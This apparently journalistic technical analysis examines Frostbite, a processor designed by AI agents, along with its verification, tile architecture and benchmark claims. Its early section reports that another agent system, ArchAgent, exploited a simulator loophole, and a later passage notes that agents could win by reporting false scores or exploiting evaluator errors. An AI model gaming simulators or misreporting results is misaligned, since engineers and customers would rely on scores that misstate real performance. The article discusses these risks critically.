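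Ideas also affect one another. For instance, two changes may remove the same bottleneck. Each might speed up the chip by 10% when tested alone, but both together would still give only 10%, and the second would waste area. With 58 changes that can each be included or left out, there are about 290 quadrillion possible designs, so the agents could try only a tiny fraction of them.

Ablations can find features that do the same job. In an ablation, a designer removes one feature from the finished design and measures what is lost. Architect Labs' timeline of the project ends with this kind of test. If two features do the same job, removing either one alone loses nothing, so a designer might remove both and lose the whole 10%.

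A search can go more seriously wrong when the agents find a flaw in the model itself. ArchAgent, another AI system for processor design, found and exploited a loophole in a popular simulator, according to the abstract of a paper carried by ScienceToStartup. The paper calls this a "simulator escape" and attributes it to tools built for people acting in good faith.

A design search can exploit a simulator's errors without any intent to cheat. If the simulator omits the delay for one kind of memory access, designs that use that access heavily will get better scores, and a search that keeps the best scores will move towards them. Testing on held-out programs offers little protection if they run on the same simulator, because the designs still benefit from the missing delay. The RTL, the layout and eventually the real chip are better checks, because each includes physical detail that the fast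 simulator omits.

Even an accurate count of clock cycles can be misleading, because it leaves out how long each cycle lasts. Suppose a change lets programs finish in 10% fewer cycles but makes the slowest path through the circuits 20% longer. Each cycle must then last 20% longer, so programs take 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as long to run, even though the model would show a 10% reduction in cycles.

*What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of an online book on computer architecture in the age of AI, makes a similar point about power, using the example of a chip limited to 3 watts. A program that searches for better designs may use a quick estimate of average power, but a decision to build the chip needs evidence about sustained heat and the final circuits. In the chapter, the human architect decides which parts of the design the search may change and when the evidence is good enough.

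Another chapter, *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, suggests that designers record six things about any such search: the task, the current state, the permitted actions, the feedback, the standard of evidence, and the person or system that decides. For Frostbite, the task and the feedback are fairly clear. Architect Labs writes that its AI systems iterated "autonomously" over every layer, but neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports how large a gain an idea needed to survive, or whether a person had to approve the 37 that did.

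### Checking the circuits against the model

After a change had worked on the model, the circuits still had to match the model's behavior. Formal verification can check this for every possible input, and a circuit that keeps a running total illustrates how.

The model has one number, T, which starts at 0. At every clock tick, it adds a new input, x, to T.

The circuit is slightly different. Its designer wanted a faster clock and therefore split the job over two ticks. Register P holds the input that has just arrived, and register S holds the sum of all the earlier ones. At every tick, the circuit adds P to S and puts the new input in P. With the inputs 5, 3 and 2, the values are:

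| Tick | Input x | Model: T | Circuit: S | Circuit: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

S is never equal to T after the start, so a simple comparison would report an error at every tick. But T always equals S + P. This equation links the two designs, and the proof that it always holds has two parts:

1. At the start, all three values are 0, and 0 = 0 + 0.
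2. Suppose that T = S + P before some tick. Afterwards, the model holds T + x. The circuit holds S + P in the first register and x in the second, which makes S + P + x. Since T was equal to S + P, the two are equal again.

The equation therefore holds after the first tick, so it also holds after the second, and so on for any inputs and any length of time.

A failed proof can also help the designer find a mistake. Suppose the designer adds a command that resets the total. The model sets T to 0, but the circuit sets only S to 0 and leaves P unchanged. The second part of the proof then fails, and a verification tool produces a counterexample in which P holds 5 when the reset arrives, so the model's total is 0 and the circuit's is 5. The designer can see at once that P is the register to fix.

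For a whole processor, the linking equation becomes a long list of conditions on thousands of registers, and finding the right conditions is much of the work. Engineers can break the task into a chain of refinement proofs, each showing that a more detailed version of the design implements the coarser version it replaces.

None of this helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the registers have 8 bits, so the largest number they can hold is 255. Adding 10 to 250 gives 260, which doesn't fit, and the usual adder circuit wraps around to 4. If the model wraps around too, the circuit matches it and the proof succeeds, even though the customer wanted the total to stop at 255.

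Designers need a check for this kind of mistake that does not depend on the model, and interaction nets make one fairly easy. The order of rewriting doesn't affect the final result, so a Vine program should give the same answer on Arcmodel as on the language's existing runtime for ordinary computers. If the answers differ, one of the two is wrong, whereas with conventional threads the difference might only mean that the timing had changed. But if the compiler translated the program into the wrong net before either of them ran it, both would give the same wrong answer.

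Architect Labs describes Frostbite as "verified end-to-end" and includes verification among the layers that its agents worked on. The phrase could mean anything from a complete chain of proofs, running from the compiler to the layout, to a large collection of tests at every stage. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot names a property that the company proved or reports a proof that the whole RTL matches Arcmodel.

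The company gave more detail about its earlier chip. *Redwood* (2026), the paper on that design, lists formal proofs among the AI system's outputs. In its press release, Architect Labs reported that every block had reached over 95% code and functional coverage with commercial tools, the company's own formal engine and tests on hardware. Coverage is the share of the code, or of a list of situations, that the tests have reached, whether or not the design behaves correctly there. In the running-total example, the inputs 5, 3 and 2 exercise every line, so code coverage is 100%, but they never make the total wrap around.

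*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) gives a precise account of how one person, directing a fleet of AI agents, went from an application to a chip design submitted for manufacture in five weeks. The paper states exactly how strongly each layer was verified. Earlier landmarks in formal verification, such as the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, took expert teams years. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but a person must still check that each one proves the right statement, and that check has not become easier to the same degree.

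Synthesis and layout followed the RTL. Designers normally use standard tools to check that the gates match the RTL and that the layout matches the gates. These checks don't show whether the chip is fast enough. Frostbite's estimated clock speed dropped from 800 to 500 MHz. The drop need not have changed any program's results, but a program that takes the same number of cycles takes 60% longer to run at the lower speed.

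### What the agents started with

Architect Labs writes that it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors". A prior here is something the designer knows or assumes before starting work. TechSpot takes the phrase to mean that the agents had no starting design to build on. That is a substantial claim, since most processor projects begin with an established instruction set and often an existing core.

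Taken literally, however, the phrase is wrong, because the agents could draw on a great deal of existing knowledge. They read the research literature, which has included interaction nets since 1990. Architect Labs recommends an essay by Tendrils Compute on why such nets suit hardware. Vine, the language of the test programs, already existed, so the agents did not have to invent a way to write programs for the chip. Agents built on large language models also begin with whatever they learned from processor textbooks, papers and code during training.

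The agents' contribution was to select an idea that few people had tried in hardware and work it out in detail, which is also how human architects usually work. It would be more surprising if the agents had arrived at interaction nets without access to Lafont's work or its successors, but nobody has reported an experiment that tests this.

People also set the goal by choosing the 25 programs and dividing them into five groups, which determined the kinds of work that counted and how much each counted. They wrote ASL as well. Architect Labs credits its approach to "the correct freedom and guardrails", and the guardrails may have shaped the result as much as the freedom did.

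*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) shows what guardrails can look like. In its experiments, agents search for the best chip for a fixed set of matrix multiplications. Their instructions set hard limits on the chip's area and on the length of its edge, where the external connections go. The agents may write and run any search program, but they must submit one concrete design each turn, and an evaluator outside the conversation recalculates its score. This prevents an agent from winning by reporting a false score, though it could still win by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator.

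Credit is hard to divide between the people and the agents because so much was prepared in advance. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents as computer architects, warns that a strong result may reflect the agent's design ability or the range of possible designs, simulator and feedback that people supplied. When researchers prepare all three, the benchmark's agents can already improve real designs on a variety of simulators. Deciding what to simulate, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach is harder.

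Frostbite's agents seem to have done some of this harder work. They compared concepts before there was a fixed range of designs to search, and they wrote the Python models for the comparison themselves. But the team deleted the misleading specification and replaced prose with a formal language. Without these two corrections to the way they worked, the agents might have produced a much worse processor.

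When Architect Labs launched in June, it said its staff had worked on more than 80 tape-outs between them and came from companies including Google, Meta and Intel. People with that experience know which estimates to distrust. A customer without chip designers, the kind Architect Labs hopes to serve, might not have noticed that the numbers in a 141-page document were impossible.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much help the agents needed, because neither TechSpot nor Faisal reports how long the project took, which AI models and how much computing power the agents used, or how many people supervised them. Architect Labs announced Redwood on 27 August and Frostbite 83 days later, but work on the two may have overlapped, so the dates don't show how long Frostbite took.

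These figures would help to test Faisal's suggestion that the limit on chip design could shift from engineers' hours to computing power and verification. The shift has largely happened at Architect Labs if one engineer checked on the agents once a day during their six weeks of work. But if ten engineers spent those weeks correcting the agents' mistakes, Frostbite took more than a year of skilled human work, in addition to the cost of computing.

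## The parts of the processor and how they work together

Frostbite is a grid of identical tiles. Each tile has a little memory of its own, and an on-chip network connects it to the others, according to ITBear's *AI设计Frostbite CPU架构 模拟能效为传统4.59倍* (2026). The full design has 16 tiles. Architect Labs ran its benchmarks on a quad, which Faisal describes as a two-by-two group of tiles with four L3 cache nodes. (L3 stands for the third level of cache.)

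Engineers have built processors from copies of one small unit before. Taylor (2007), in *Tiled Microprocessors*, examined arrays of identical tiles, connected by a special low-latency network, as a way around the limits that keep conventional processors from growing. Tiling appeals to engineers because they can lay out and check one tile, then copy it, and because the wires inside a tile stay short however many tiles the chip has.

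### Inside a tile

The model of computation requires a tile to store nodes, find active pairs, rewrite them and make room for the new nodes. Neither ITBear nor TechSpot describes the circuits that do this. The following is a simple design, and Frostbite's own circuits may work differently.

The memory could give each node a numbered slot that records the node's type and where each of its wires leads. The sum 1 + 1 would then take up five slots:

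| Slot | Type | Principal port leads to | Auxiliary ports lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | principal port of 2 | principal port of 4; the output |
| 2 | S | principal port of 1 | principal port of 3 |
| 3 | Z | auxiliary port of 2 | – |
| 4 | S | auxiliary port of 1 | principal port of 5 |
| 5 | Z | auxiliary port of 4 | – |

Slots 1 and 2 are an active pair because their principal ports lead to each other. To find such pairs, the tile only has to check the wires it has just connected, since searching its whole memory would take far too long. The first interaction sends the S to the output and moves Add on to the Z in slot 3, which creates three new wires. One of them joins two principal ports, so the tile adds slots 1 and 3 to its list of active pairs.

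Everything on that list is ready to run, so the tile can take the next pair without the checks that a conventional core makes before it starts an instruction.

### The instruction set

Architect Labs describes the instruction set as new and "built from the ground up". ITBear and TechSpot don't list its instructions, so we know only in outline what the hardware offers a compiler.

A conventional core keeps the address of its next instruction in a register called the program counter. It fetches the instruction from that address, decodes its bits to identify the operation, and issues it to a suitable circuit. In an interaction net, the types of the two nodes in an active pair determine the operation. Lafont's universal system has six possible pairs, and a system with 16 node types has 136, which is few enough for a small lookup circuit.

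A practical instruction set also needs ordinary arithmetic on binary numbers and a way to call functions. A compiler can store each function as a piece of net, and a call copies that piece into a tile's memory. This copying is the closest thing to fetching instructions, but one call can bring in many nodes, and the tile can work on them for a while before it needs more.

### How idle tiles find work

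A net may start on one tile, leaving the others idle. Frostbite spreads the work through work stealing, a technique common in parallel software since the 1990s.

In software, each worker thread keeps its own list of tasks. It adds new tasks to one end and takes its next task from the same end, so it runs the newest first. A thread with an empty list takes the oldest task from the other end of another thread's list. If the program works by splitting a problem into halves, the oldest task is usually the biggest, so the thread that takes it can work for longer before it has to take another.

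The operating system makes this slow for small tasks. Ropert (2026), in *What makes a game tick?*, explains that software schedulers usually let an idle worker "spin", checking repeatedly for new tasks, before it goes to sleep. Spinning wastes power, but on Windows a sleeping thread takes 4 to 15 microseconds to resume after another thread signals that there is work. At Frostbite's final clock speed of 500 MHz, that is 2,000 to 7,500 clock cycles.

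A circuit could look at a neighbour's list in a few cycles, without involving an operating system. For example, handing over a piece of work that takes 50 cycles is worthwhile if the handover takes five cycles, but not if it takes 2,000. Hardware work stealing therefore lets a program share much smaller pieces of work, and interaction nets produce many of them.

Each Frostbite tile first does its own work, then looks for work at neighbouring tiles, and goes inactive if it finds none. According to PC Format, this makes a central scheduler unnecessary. Such a scheduler would have to track every tile, and messages to and from it would get longer and more frequent as the chip grew.

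An inactive tile can save power in two ways. It can stop its clock, which keeps its registers from switching and lets it restart within a few cycles, although its transistors still leak current. Or it can cut the power, which also stops the leakage but takes longer to reverse and erases any memory that loses its supply. An idle tile may still hold nodes that belong to a computation elsewhere, so cutting power to the whole tile would lose part of the program. TechSpot writes that idle tiles "power down" and ITBear that they enter an idle state. Either phrase could describe a stopped clock.

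ITBear reports that no human designer explicitly specified work stealing. The agents recognised, without being asked, that this familiar software technique suited the hardware. Architect Labs was surprised to find features in the design "that would have otherwise been difficult to architect", but work stealing is not a very good example. An engineer with a background in parallel software would probably think of it quickly, and the agents had read research papers.

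### A small program on a quad

Suppose a program counts the prime numbers in a range. It splits the range into halves and each half into quarters, counts the primes in each quarter, and adds up the results. Splitting, adding, and sending something to a neighbouring tile each take one step. Counting the primes in a quarter takes ten steps. The program starts on tile A. Tiles B and C are next to A, while D is diagonally opposite and can exchange work only with B and C.

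| Step | Tile A | Tile B | Tile C | Tile D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | splits the range | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | splits the left half | takes the right half | idle | idle |
| 3 | starts quarter 1 | splits the right half | takes quarter 2 | idle |
| 4 | quarter 1 | starts quarter 3 | starts quarter 2 | takes quarter 4 |
| 5–12 | finishes quarter 1 | quarter 3 | quarter 2 | starts quarter 4 |
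| 13 | idle | finishes quarter 3 | finishes quarter 2 | quarter 4 |
| 14 | idle | idle | sends its count to A | finishes quarter 4 |
| 15 | adds quarters 1 and 2 | idle | idle | sends its count to B |
| 16 | idle | adds quarters 3 and 4 | idle | idle |
| 17 | idle | sends its sum to A | idle | idle |
| 18 | adds the two sums | idle | idle | idle |

When tile B takes the right half, the wire from that half's output still leads to the final addition on tile A. Once B has computed the sum, the wire carries it to A, so the programmer doesn't have to write any code to return it.

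A single tile would need 46 steps, so the quad, which takes 18, is about 2.6 times as fast. If messages took no time, the quad would finish in 14 steps. The other four steps are the two thefts that get quarter 4 to tile D and the two messages that return its result to tile A.

The speed-up depends heavily on how much work each theft provides. If counting a quarter took only two steps, the quad would need 10 steps and a single tile 14, a speed-up of 1.4. If counting a quarter took 100 steps, the speed-up would be almost 3.8.

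The tiles are often idle, even in this well-balanced program. The table has 72 places, one for each of the four tiles at each of the 18 steps. Computation fills 46 of them and communication fills six. In the remaining 20, a tile could save energy by going inactive.

### What the design leaves out

Frostbite's designers could omit or shrink several large parts of a conventional multicore processor because the steps of an interaction net are local and every value has one owner.

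| Conventional hardware | Its job | What does the job in Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-order machinery | finds instructions that can run early | the net itself, in which every active pair is ready |
| Coherence protocol | keeps several copies of a value the same | single ownership, so there are no copies to keep the same |
| Large shared caches | keep data that any core may need | small memories in the tiles, backed by L3 nodes |
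| Central scheduling | gives work to idle cores | work stealing between neighbours |

If tile B needs a number that tile A holds, the number can move to B. A then no longer has it, so there is no old copy to invalidate. If both tiles need the number, a duplicator in the program makes a copy for each.

Moving a node still requires some bookkeeping. Up to three other nodes may record where an Add node is, and their records become wrong when the node moves to another tile. The hardware has to update them or leave a forwarding address. It also has to coordinate two tiles when they reattach opposite ends of the same wire at the same time. These are much smaller jobs than tracking every cached copy in a chip.

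Architect Labs writes that local memories remove "much of" the area and power of large caching subsystems. Frostbite still has a memory hierarchy, since its L3 nodes are caches.

### New costs

Communication between tiles is the most obvious new source of delay. Suppose an interaction takes one cycle if all its wires stay within a tile and ten if one of them leads to another tile. If only 5% of interactions involve a wire to another tile, the average rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 cycles, and the program needs 45% more cycles. The delay therefore depends heavily on how many wires connect a stolen piece of the net to the rest. Half of a prime count is a good piece to steal because it has only one such wire, while a piece from the middle of a dense graph could have hundreds.

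Communication would be harder across the full grid than within a quad. If the 16 tiles form a four-by-four square and messages travel from neighbour to neighbour, two tiles are 2.7 hops apart on average, compared with 1.3 in a quad, and the longest trip is six hops instead of two. A test on a single quad doesn't include these longer trips.

Local memories can also fill up. At 8 bytes per node, as in HVM2, 16 kilobytes would hold 2,048 nodes. Whether a program fits can depend on the order in which a tile does its work. Suppose a program splits a problem in two, then splits each half again, and so on for 20 levels. A tile that always continues with the newest piece leaves one piece waiting at each level, so no more than about 20 are ever waiting. A tile that always takes the oldest piece splits everything on one level before starting the next, and ends up with 2^20 pieces, or more than a million.

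Work stealing adds to the pressure on local memory, because a tile that takes work also needs space for it. Once a local memory is full, the hardware has to move nodes to an L3 node, where access is slower and uses more energy. In the worst case the machine gets stuck, because a constructor and a duplicator become four nodes when they interact, and a completely full memory has no room for them. A tile could avoid this by keeping a few slots in reserve and starting with the pairs that shrink the net, such as two constructors that cancel out.

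Uneven work is a problem for any parallel machine, and work stealing helps only if there are tasks waiting to be taken. On a long chain of dependent steps, one tile works and the other three go inactive. The inactive tiles use little energy, but the customer has still paid for their silicon.

If Frostbite's tiles steal only from their neighbours, messages stay short, but work has to spread outwards one tile at a time, so a tile in the far corner of the grid may wait a long time for its first task. Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved in the 1990s that, for a large class of programs, work stealing takes an average time of at most the total work divided by the number of workers, plus a constant multiple of the critical path. The upper limit for the five-queens puzzle, 2,921 / 4 + 262 steps, has a similar form. But the proof is for a method in which an idle worker picks its victim at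 random from all the others, so it doesn't cover stealing only from neighbours.

### Area and clock speed

One quad measures 0.792 square millimetres on a 7-nanometre process, compared with 0.895 for the reference core, according to Faisal. Four quads would take up about 3.2 square millimetres, plus any wiring between them.

The clock speed fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout, so each clock cycle grew from 1.25 to 2 nanoseconds. If the layout runs as fast as its circuits allow, the slowest path between two registers takes up to 0.75 nanoseconds longer than the synthesis tool estimated.

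Wires usually cause most of such a difference, because the synthesis tool has to estimate their lengths before the gates have final positions. A plain wire's delay grows roughly with the square of its length, because a longer wire has more resistance and needs more charge. If a wire turns out twice as long as estimated, its delay is about four times the estimate. Engineers can break up long wires with repeaters, small gates that refresh the signal, but each repeater adds some delay.

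Other delays appear only in the layout. Wires have to detour around crowded areas. The clock signal reaches some registers slightly earlier than others, so part of every cycle has to serve as a safety margin. The supply voltage drops slightly where many gates switch at once, which slows those gates.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the gates on a path take 0.8 nanoseconds and the synthesis tool allows 0.45 for wires, for a total of 1.25. If the wires in the layout take 1.05 nanoseconds and the safety margin adds 0.15, the path now needs 2 nanoseconds, even though the gates haven't changed.

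Neither Faisal nor ITBear identifies the slow path in Frostbite. If it runs through a single tile, designers could split its work over two clock cycles and recover some speed, though that operation would take one more cycle. They may also have chosen to keep the slower clock because Architect Labs was aiming for performance per watt, and a lower target speed lets the layout tool use smaller gates, which take less area and power.

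### How much each part contributed

Among published accounts, ITBear's breakdown of energy use, averaged over 20 programs, comes closest to explaining where the gain comes from. Distributing the clock signal takes 49% of the reference core's energy and 41% of Frostbite's. Memory takes 57% of the remaining energy in the reference core and 38% in Frostbite. Fetching, decoding and issuing instructions takes 27% of that remaining energy in the reference core and 6% in Frostbite, where the network and scheduler also take 26%.

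The percentages are shares of two different totals, but the efficiency ratio can put them on one scale. If the reference core uses 100 units of energy to run a program, Frostbite uses about 22.

| Use of energy | Reference core | Frostbite | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock distribution | 49 | 9 | 40 |
| Memory | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| Fetch, decode and issue | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Network and scheduler | – | 3 | −3 |
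| Everything else | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 78 |

These figures are rough because the shares come from 20 programs and the ratio of 4.59 comes from 25. Even so, the new network and scheduler seem to add little, about 3 units, compared with the 37 saved in memory and instruction handling together.

About half of the total saving is in the clock, which is not one of the two advantages that Architect Labs derives from interaction nets. Interaction nets may still contribute indirectly. A clock network uses energy at every tick, even when the circuits it feeds are doing nothing useful, so a program that finishes in fewer ticks uses less. Running four tiles at once would reduce the number of ticks, and stopping the clock in idle tiles would also save energy. But so would a smaller or simpler clock network, which a designer could also build for a conventional core.

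The breakdown doesn't separate the 37 ideas that the agents kept. If the whole factor of 4.59 had come from 37 equal improvements, each would have raised performance per watt by only about 4%. ITBear reports that Arcmodel's power estimates were at first off by as much as 250%, and that the agents brought the error below 5%. A typical improvement could therefore be smaller than the error in the model. Much of that error cancels when the agents use the same model to compare two similar designs, but not when a change affects the part that the model estimates wrongly. The agents also had to build each change as a circuit and measure its power before they could keep it, which is a better test of small gains.

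How much a feature helps also depends on the program. Work stealing probably matters a lot for quicksort, which often splits a list into very unequal parts. It should matter much less for matrix multiplication, where a compiler can give every tile the same amount of work in advance.

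## Benchmark results and the core they were measured against

Architect Labs tested one quad, a two-by-two group of tiles, against one conventional core. The quad is about 12% smaller (0.792 square millimetres against 0.895), so the test compares what the two designs can do with roughly the same amount of silicon. This is a reasonable way to compare four small tiles with one larger core, because customers pay for area rather than the number of cores.

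Both sides ran the same 25 programs. Dosi notes that every published measurement of Frostbite comes from simulation. A simulator can count the clock cycles a program needs, and dividing that count by the clock speed gives the running time. The quad's area comes from its 7-nanometre layout, and its power from models.

Less is public about how the company obtained the reference core's figures. Architect Labs calls the core "silicon-proven", which means somebody has manufactured it and it works. The term doesn't mean anyone measured its power on a real chip for this test. The company may have run the core's circuit description through the same tools as Frostbite's, or it may have taken figures from an existing product. The first method would be fairer, because many errors in the tools would affect both designs equally and cancel out in the ratio. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports which method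 the company used.

### The results

| Programs | Number | Performance per watt, relative to the reference core |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | 10 | 6.02 |
| Held-out set | 15 | 3.83 |
| All programs | 25 | 4.59 |
| conv2d (held-out) | 1 | 23.12 |
| fib (held-out) | 1 | 1.15 |

Performance per area was 8.77 times that of the reference core.

The averages are geometric means, which suit ratios better than ordinary averages do. Suppose chip A is four times as efficient as chip B on one program and a quarter as efficient on another. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125, so A looks more than twice as efficient as B. But B's ratios to A are 0.25 and 4, so B also looks more than twice as efficient as A. The geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1, so the chips are correctly rated as equal.

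The published averages agree with one another. The search set has 10 of the 25 programs and the held-out set has 15, so the overall mean should be

6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) ≈ 2.05 × 2.24 ≈ 4.59.

For a new program, 3.83 is a better guide than 4.59, because the agents tuned the design on the programs that scored 6.02. Downing puts the 3.83 figure directly under the headline.

One program has a large effect even on that figure. Dividing conv2d out of the held-out average leaves

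(3.83^15 / 23.12)^(1/14) ≈ 3.37.

The overall average would be about 4.29 without conv2d, but dropping only the best-looking result is a harsh test. Without conv2d and fib, the two extremes, the other 13 held-out programs average about 3.66, so the typical held-out result is well above 1 whether or not those two are included.

Luck may explain part of the gap between the two sets. The scores for conv2d and fib are so far apart that the held-out set would have a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.8 even if the other 13 programs all had the same score. If the search set varies as much, a random division of the programs would produce a gap as wide as 6.02 to 3.83 about once in 15 tries, and more often if the other programs' scores also vary. On its own, the gap is therefore weak evidence that the agents fitted the design to the search set.

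### What an average leaves out

A customer's savings on electricity depend on how much energy each program uses, so a geometric mean of benchmark scores doesn't predict them. If a customer runs only conv2d and fib, and the reference core uses 50 units of energy a day on each, Frostbite would need 50 / 23.12 ≈ 2.2 units for conv2d and 50 / 1.15 ≈ 43.5 for fib, or 45.6 in total. Total energy use would fall by a factor of 2.2, but the geometric mean of the two scores is 5.2. Nearly all the remaining energy would go to fib, so further improvements to conv2d would save almost nothing.

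Fib scores low even though it has plenty of parallel work, probably because the overhead of each call is large compared with the arithmetic. To find a Fibonacci number, the program calls itself twice, and the two calls are independent. Each call does only a comparison, two subtractions and an addition, which a conventional core handles in its registers within a few cycles. An interaction net has to bring in a copy of the function for every call, connect it and later remove the used nodes. Four tiles doing this work in parallel use about as much energy in total as one tile would.

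Conv2d filters an image by multiplying each pixel and its neighbours by a small set of weights and adding up the products. Most of these calculations are independent of one another, and the filter uses the same weights across the whole image. Frostbite should therefore beat the reference core on this program, but parallelism alone doesn't explain a factor of 23 in energy. Dividing the work equally among four tiles gets it done sooner but doesn't reduce the total. The rest of the gain must come from Frostbite using less energy for each multiplication, or from the reference core running the program inefficiently.

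### Speed and power behind the two ratios

The headline ratios don't directly give Frostbite's speed. It can be worked out from them, provided that both come from the same runs and that the company used the two areas given above. Performance per area is speed divided by area, so multiplying by the ratio of the areas gives the ratio of the speeds:

8.77 × (0.792 / 0.895) ≈ 7.8.

Performance per watt is speed divided by power, so the power ratio is

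7.8 / 4.59 ≈ 1.7.

On these assumptions, the quad is on average almost eight times as fast as the reference core and draws about 70% more power while it runs. It uses less energy because it finishes much sooner. On a task where the reference core draws 1 watt for 10 seconds and uses 10 joules, the quad would draw about 1.7 watts for 1.3 seconds and use 2.2 joules.

The quad delivers 8.77 times the reference core's performance per area but only 4.59 times its performance per watt, so each square millimetre draws about 1.9 times as much power. Despite its better efficiency, the quad therefore concentrates more heat in a smaller space. In a phone or a densely packed server, cooling limits could force the designers to lower the clock speed or leave some tiles idle, and either would reduce the advantage in performance per area.

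The derived speed is also hard to explain given how small a tile is. Even if all four tiles were always busy, each would have to be 1.9 times as fast as the reference core. Real programs leave some tiles idle. In the prime-counting example in the previous section, a quad was about 2.6 times as fast as one tile, and with that speedup each tile would need to be three times as fast as the reference core. Yet a tile and its share of the L3 nodes take up about 0.2 square millimetres, less than a quarter of the reference core's area.

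The implied difference is larger on conv2d. If the quad drew 1.7 times the reference core's power on this program too, it ran conv2d about 39 times as fast, or almost ten times as fast per tile. A plain loop for this filter needs about seven instructions for each multiplication (two loads, the multiplication, an addition, an address update, a comparison and a jump), and a dual-issue core takes at least 3.5 cycles to start them. At the same clock speed, a tile ten times as fast would have to finish nearly three multiplications per cycle.

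These numbers could have innocent explanations. A tile may have several multipliers, an interaction may do the work of several ordinary instructions, or the reference core may spend much of its time waiting for data. But running the reference core at an unsuitable clock speed or with poorly optimised code would produce the same numbers, so the test conditions matter a great deal.

### The unnamed reference core

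Knowing the core's identity would settle many of these questions, because outsiders could then look up its normal clock speed, cache sizes and scores on other tests. Faisal and TechSpot both report that Architect Labs won't disclose it for legal reasons. That is plausible, since licences for commercial processor designs and chip-design software often restrict publishing benchmark results.

Arm's Cortex-A53, a well-known core of the same general kind, gives some idea of the reference core. *Multi-Issue and Modern Superscalar CPUs*, a set of ShanghaiTech lecture slides, describes the A53 as a classic in-order, dual-issue design. It is a low-power core that handles each instruction in eight stages. Nothing published identifies the A53 as the reference core, but it shows that a superscalar core can be modest.

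TechSpot treats the choice of a modest core as a weakness of the comparison. It is one for raw speed, because a laptop core would be much harder to beat, but a small core can be harder to beat on efficiency. By an old industry rule of thumb, a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area, so a core four times as large would be only twice as fast and have half the performance per area. Large out-of-order cores also use a lot of energy to find instructions that can run early. Frostbite's lead in performance per watt might therefore be greater against a server core than against this one.

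It might also be smaller, because out-of-order designs can be efficient. Apple uses them even for the low-power cores in its phones, and such a core can finish a program in fewer cycles and then idle. A single comparison with a small core doesn't show how Frostbite would perform against either type. PC Format's headline goes too far by extending the claim to the solutions "available on the market".

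Other companies do name the processors they compare theirs with. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) describes a test in which Arm compared a new data-centre processor with AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven workloads, using a method it developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Arm's processor was on average 20% faster per chip, but Arm's model of a full rack of servers gave it almost twice the performance. If rack performance grows in proportion to the number of chips, Arm must have assumed that a rack holds about 1.7 times as many of its chips as AMD's. A buyer can dispute that assumption because the EPYC 9755 is a product with published specifications.

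*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) reports on another agent-designed core, which uses the open RISC-V instruction set. On CoreMark, a small standard benchmark, it completed 730.6 rounds per second at 130.137 MHz, or 5.61 per megahertz. That was 12% above the published result for NaxRiscv, an existing open-source core. On Embench-IoT, a collection of 18 programs, it scored 1.759 times as high as Arm's Cortex-M4 after correction for clock speed. Both benchmarks are public, so anyone can test another core and add it to the comparison.

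### Clock speeds and voltage

The company gives two clock speeds for Frostbite, 800 MHz at synthesis and 500 MHz in the final layout. If the headline figures assume 800 MHz and the finished chip runs at 500 MHz, every program takes 1.6 times as long. The speed ratio then falls from 7.8 to about 4.9, and performance per area from 8.77 to 5.5.

Performance per watt would change much less. At the same voltage, a program causes about the same number of switches from 0 to 1 at either clock speed, so it uses about the same switching energy. Only the leakage energy grows with running time. If leakage made up 10% of Frostbite's energy at 800 MHz, a 60% longer running time would raise the total energy by 6% and lower the ratio from 4.59 to about 4.3.

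The reference core's clock speed matters just as much. Suppose the core normally runs at 1.5 GHz and did so in the test, while the quad ran at 500 MHz. The core would complete three cycles for each of the quad's, so to be 7.8 times as fast, the quad would have to do as much in one cycle as the core does in about 23. Even if the core started only one instruction per cycle on average, each tile would have to do the work of about six instructions per cycle. That seems too much for such a small circuit, so the clock speeds in the test were probably closer together.

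Equal clock speeds make it easier to compare the two architectures, but they could put the comparison core at a disadvantage. To reach 1.5 GHz, designers use larger gates and split the work into more stages, with registers between them. The larger gates and added registers take up area and use energy at any clock speed. If Architect Labs ran such a core at 500 MHz, it had the extra area and energy use of a 1.5 GHz design without the speed. At 1.5 GHz, it would finish programs up to three times as quickly, and Frostbite's lead in performance per area could drop from 8.77 times to 2.9 times.

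The voltage could have a similar effect on performance per watt. A core running at a third of its normal speed can usually run at a lower voltage. If the company kept it at 1 volt when 0.8 would have been enough, the core used 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as much switching energy as necessary. Ignoring leakage, correcting for this would reduce the ratio to 4.59 / 1.56 ≈ 2.9. The same correction could raise the ratio if Frostbite's voltage was also higher than necessary.

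### The code on each side

Frostbite's test programs are written in Vine, a language that compiles to interaction nets. The reference core's versions would most naturally be written in C or C++ and compiled with the usual optimisations. Architect Labs illustrates the five-queens puzzle with a C++ program, but this doesn't show how it prepared the benchmarks. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot names the compiler or its settings.

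These choices can outweigh differences between chips. The same C program often runs several times faster with optimisation switched on, because the compiler keeps values in registers and removes repeated calculations. Running the Vine programs on the reference core through a software runtime would be an even worse test, because it would mostly measure the time spent imitating interactions in software.

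Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The Cortex-A53's vector registers hold 128 bits, enough for four 32-bit numbers, so a program that multiplies long rows of numbers can run up to four times as fast as one that handles them one at a time. The speedup is often smaller because, according to ShanghaiTech, a single queue feeds the A53's vector units, which can delay programs that use them heavily.

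Conv2d is the kind of program that vector instructions typically speed up. If the reference core ran it without them, and using them would have made it four times as fast at the same power, then rerunning it with them would lower Frostbite's Conv2d score from 23.12 to 5.8. That change alone would reduce the held-out average from 3.83 to about 3.5.

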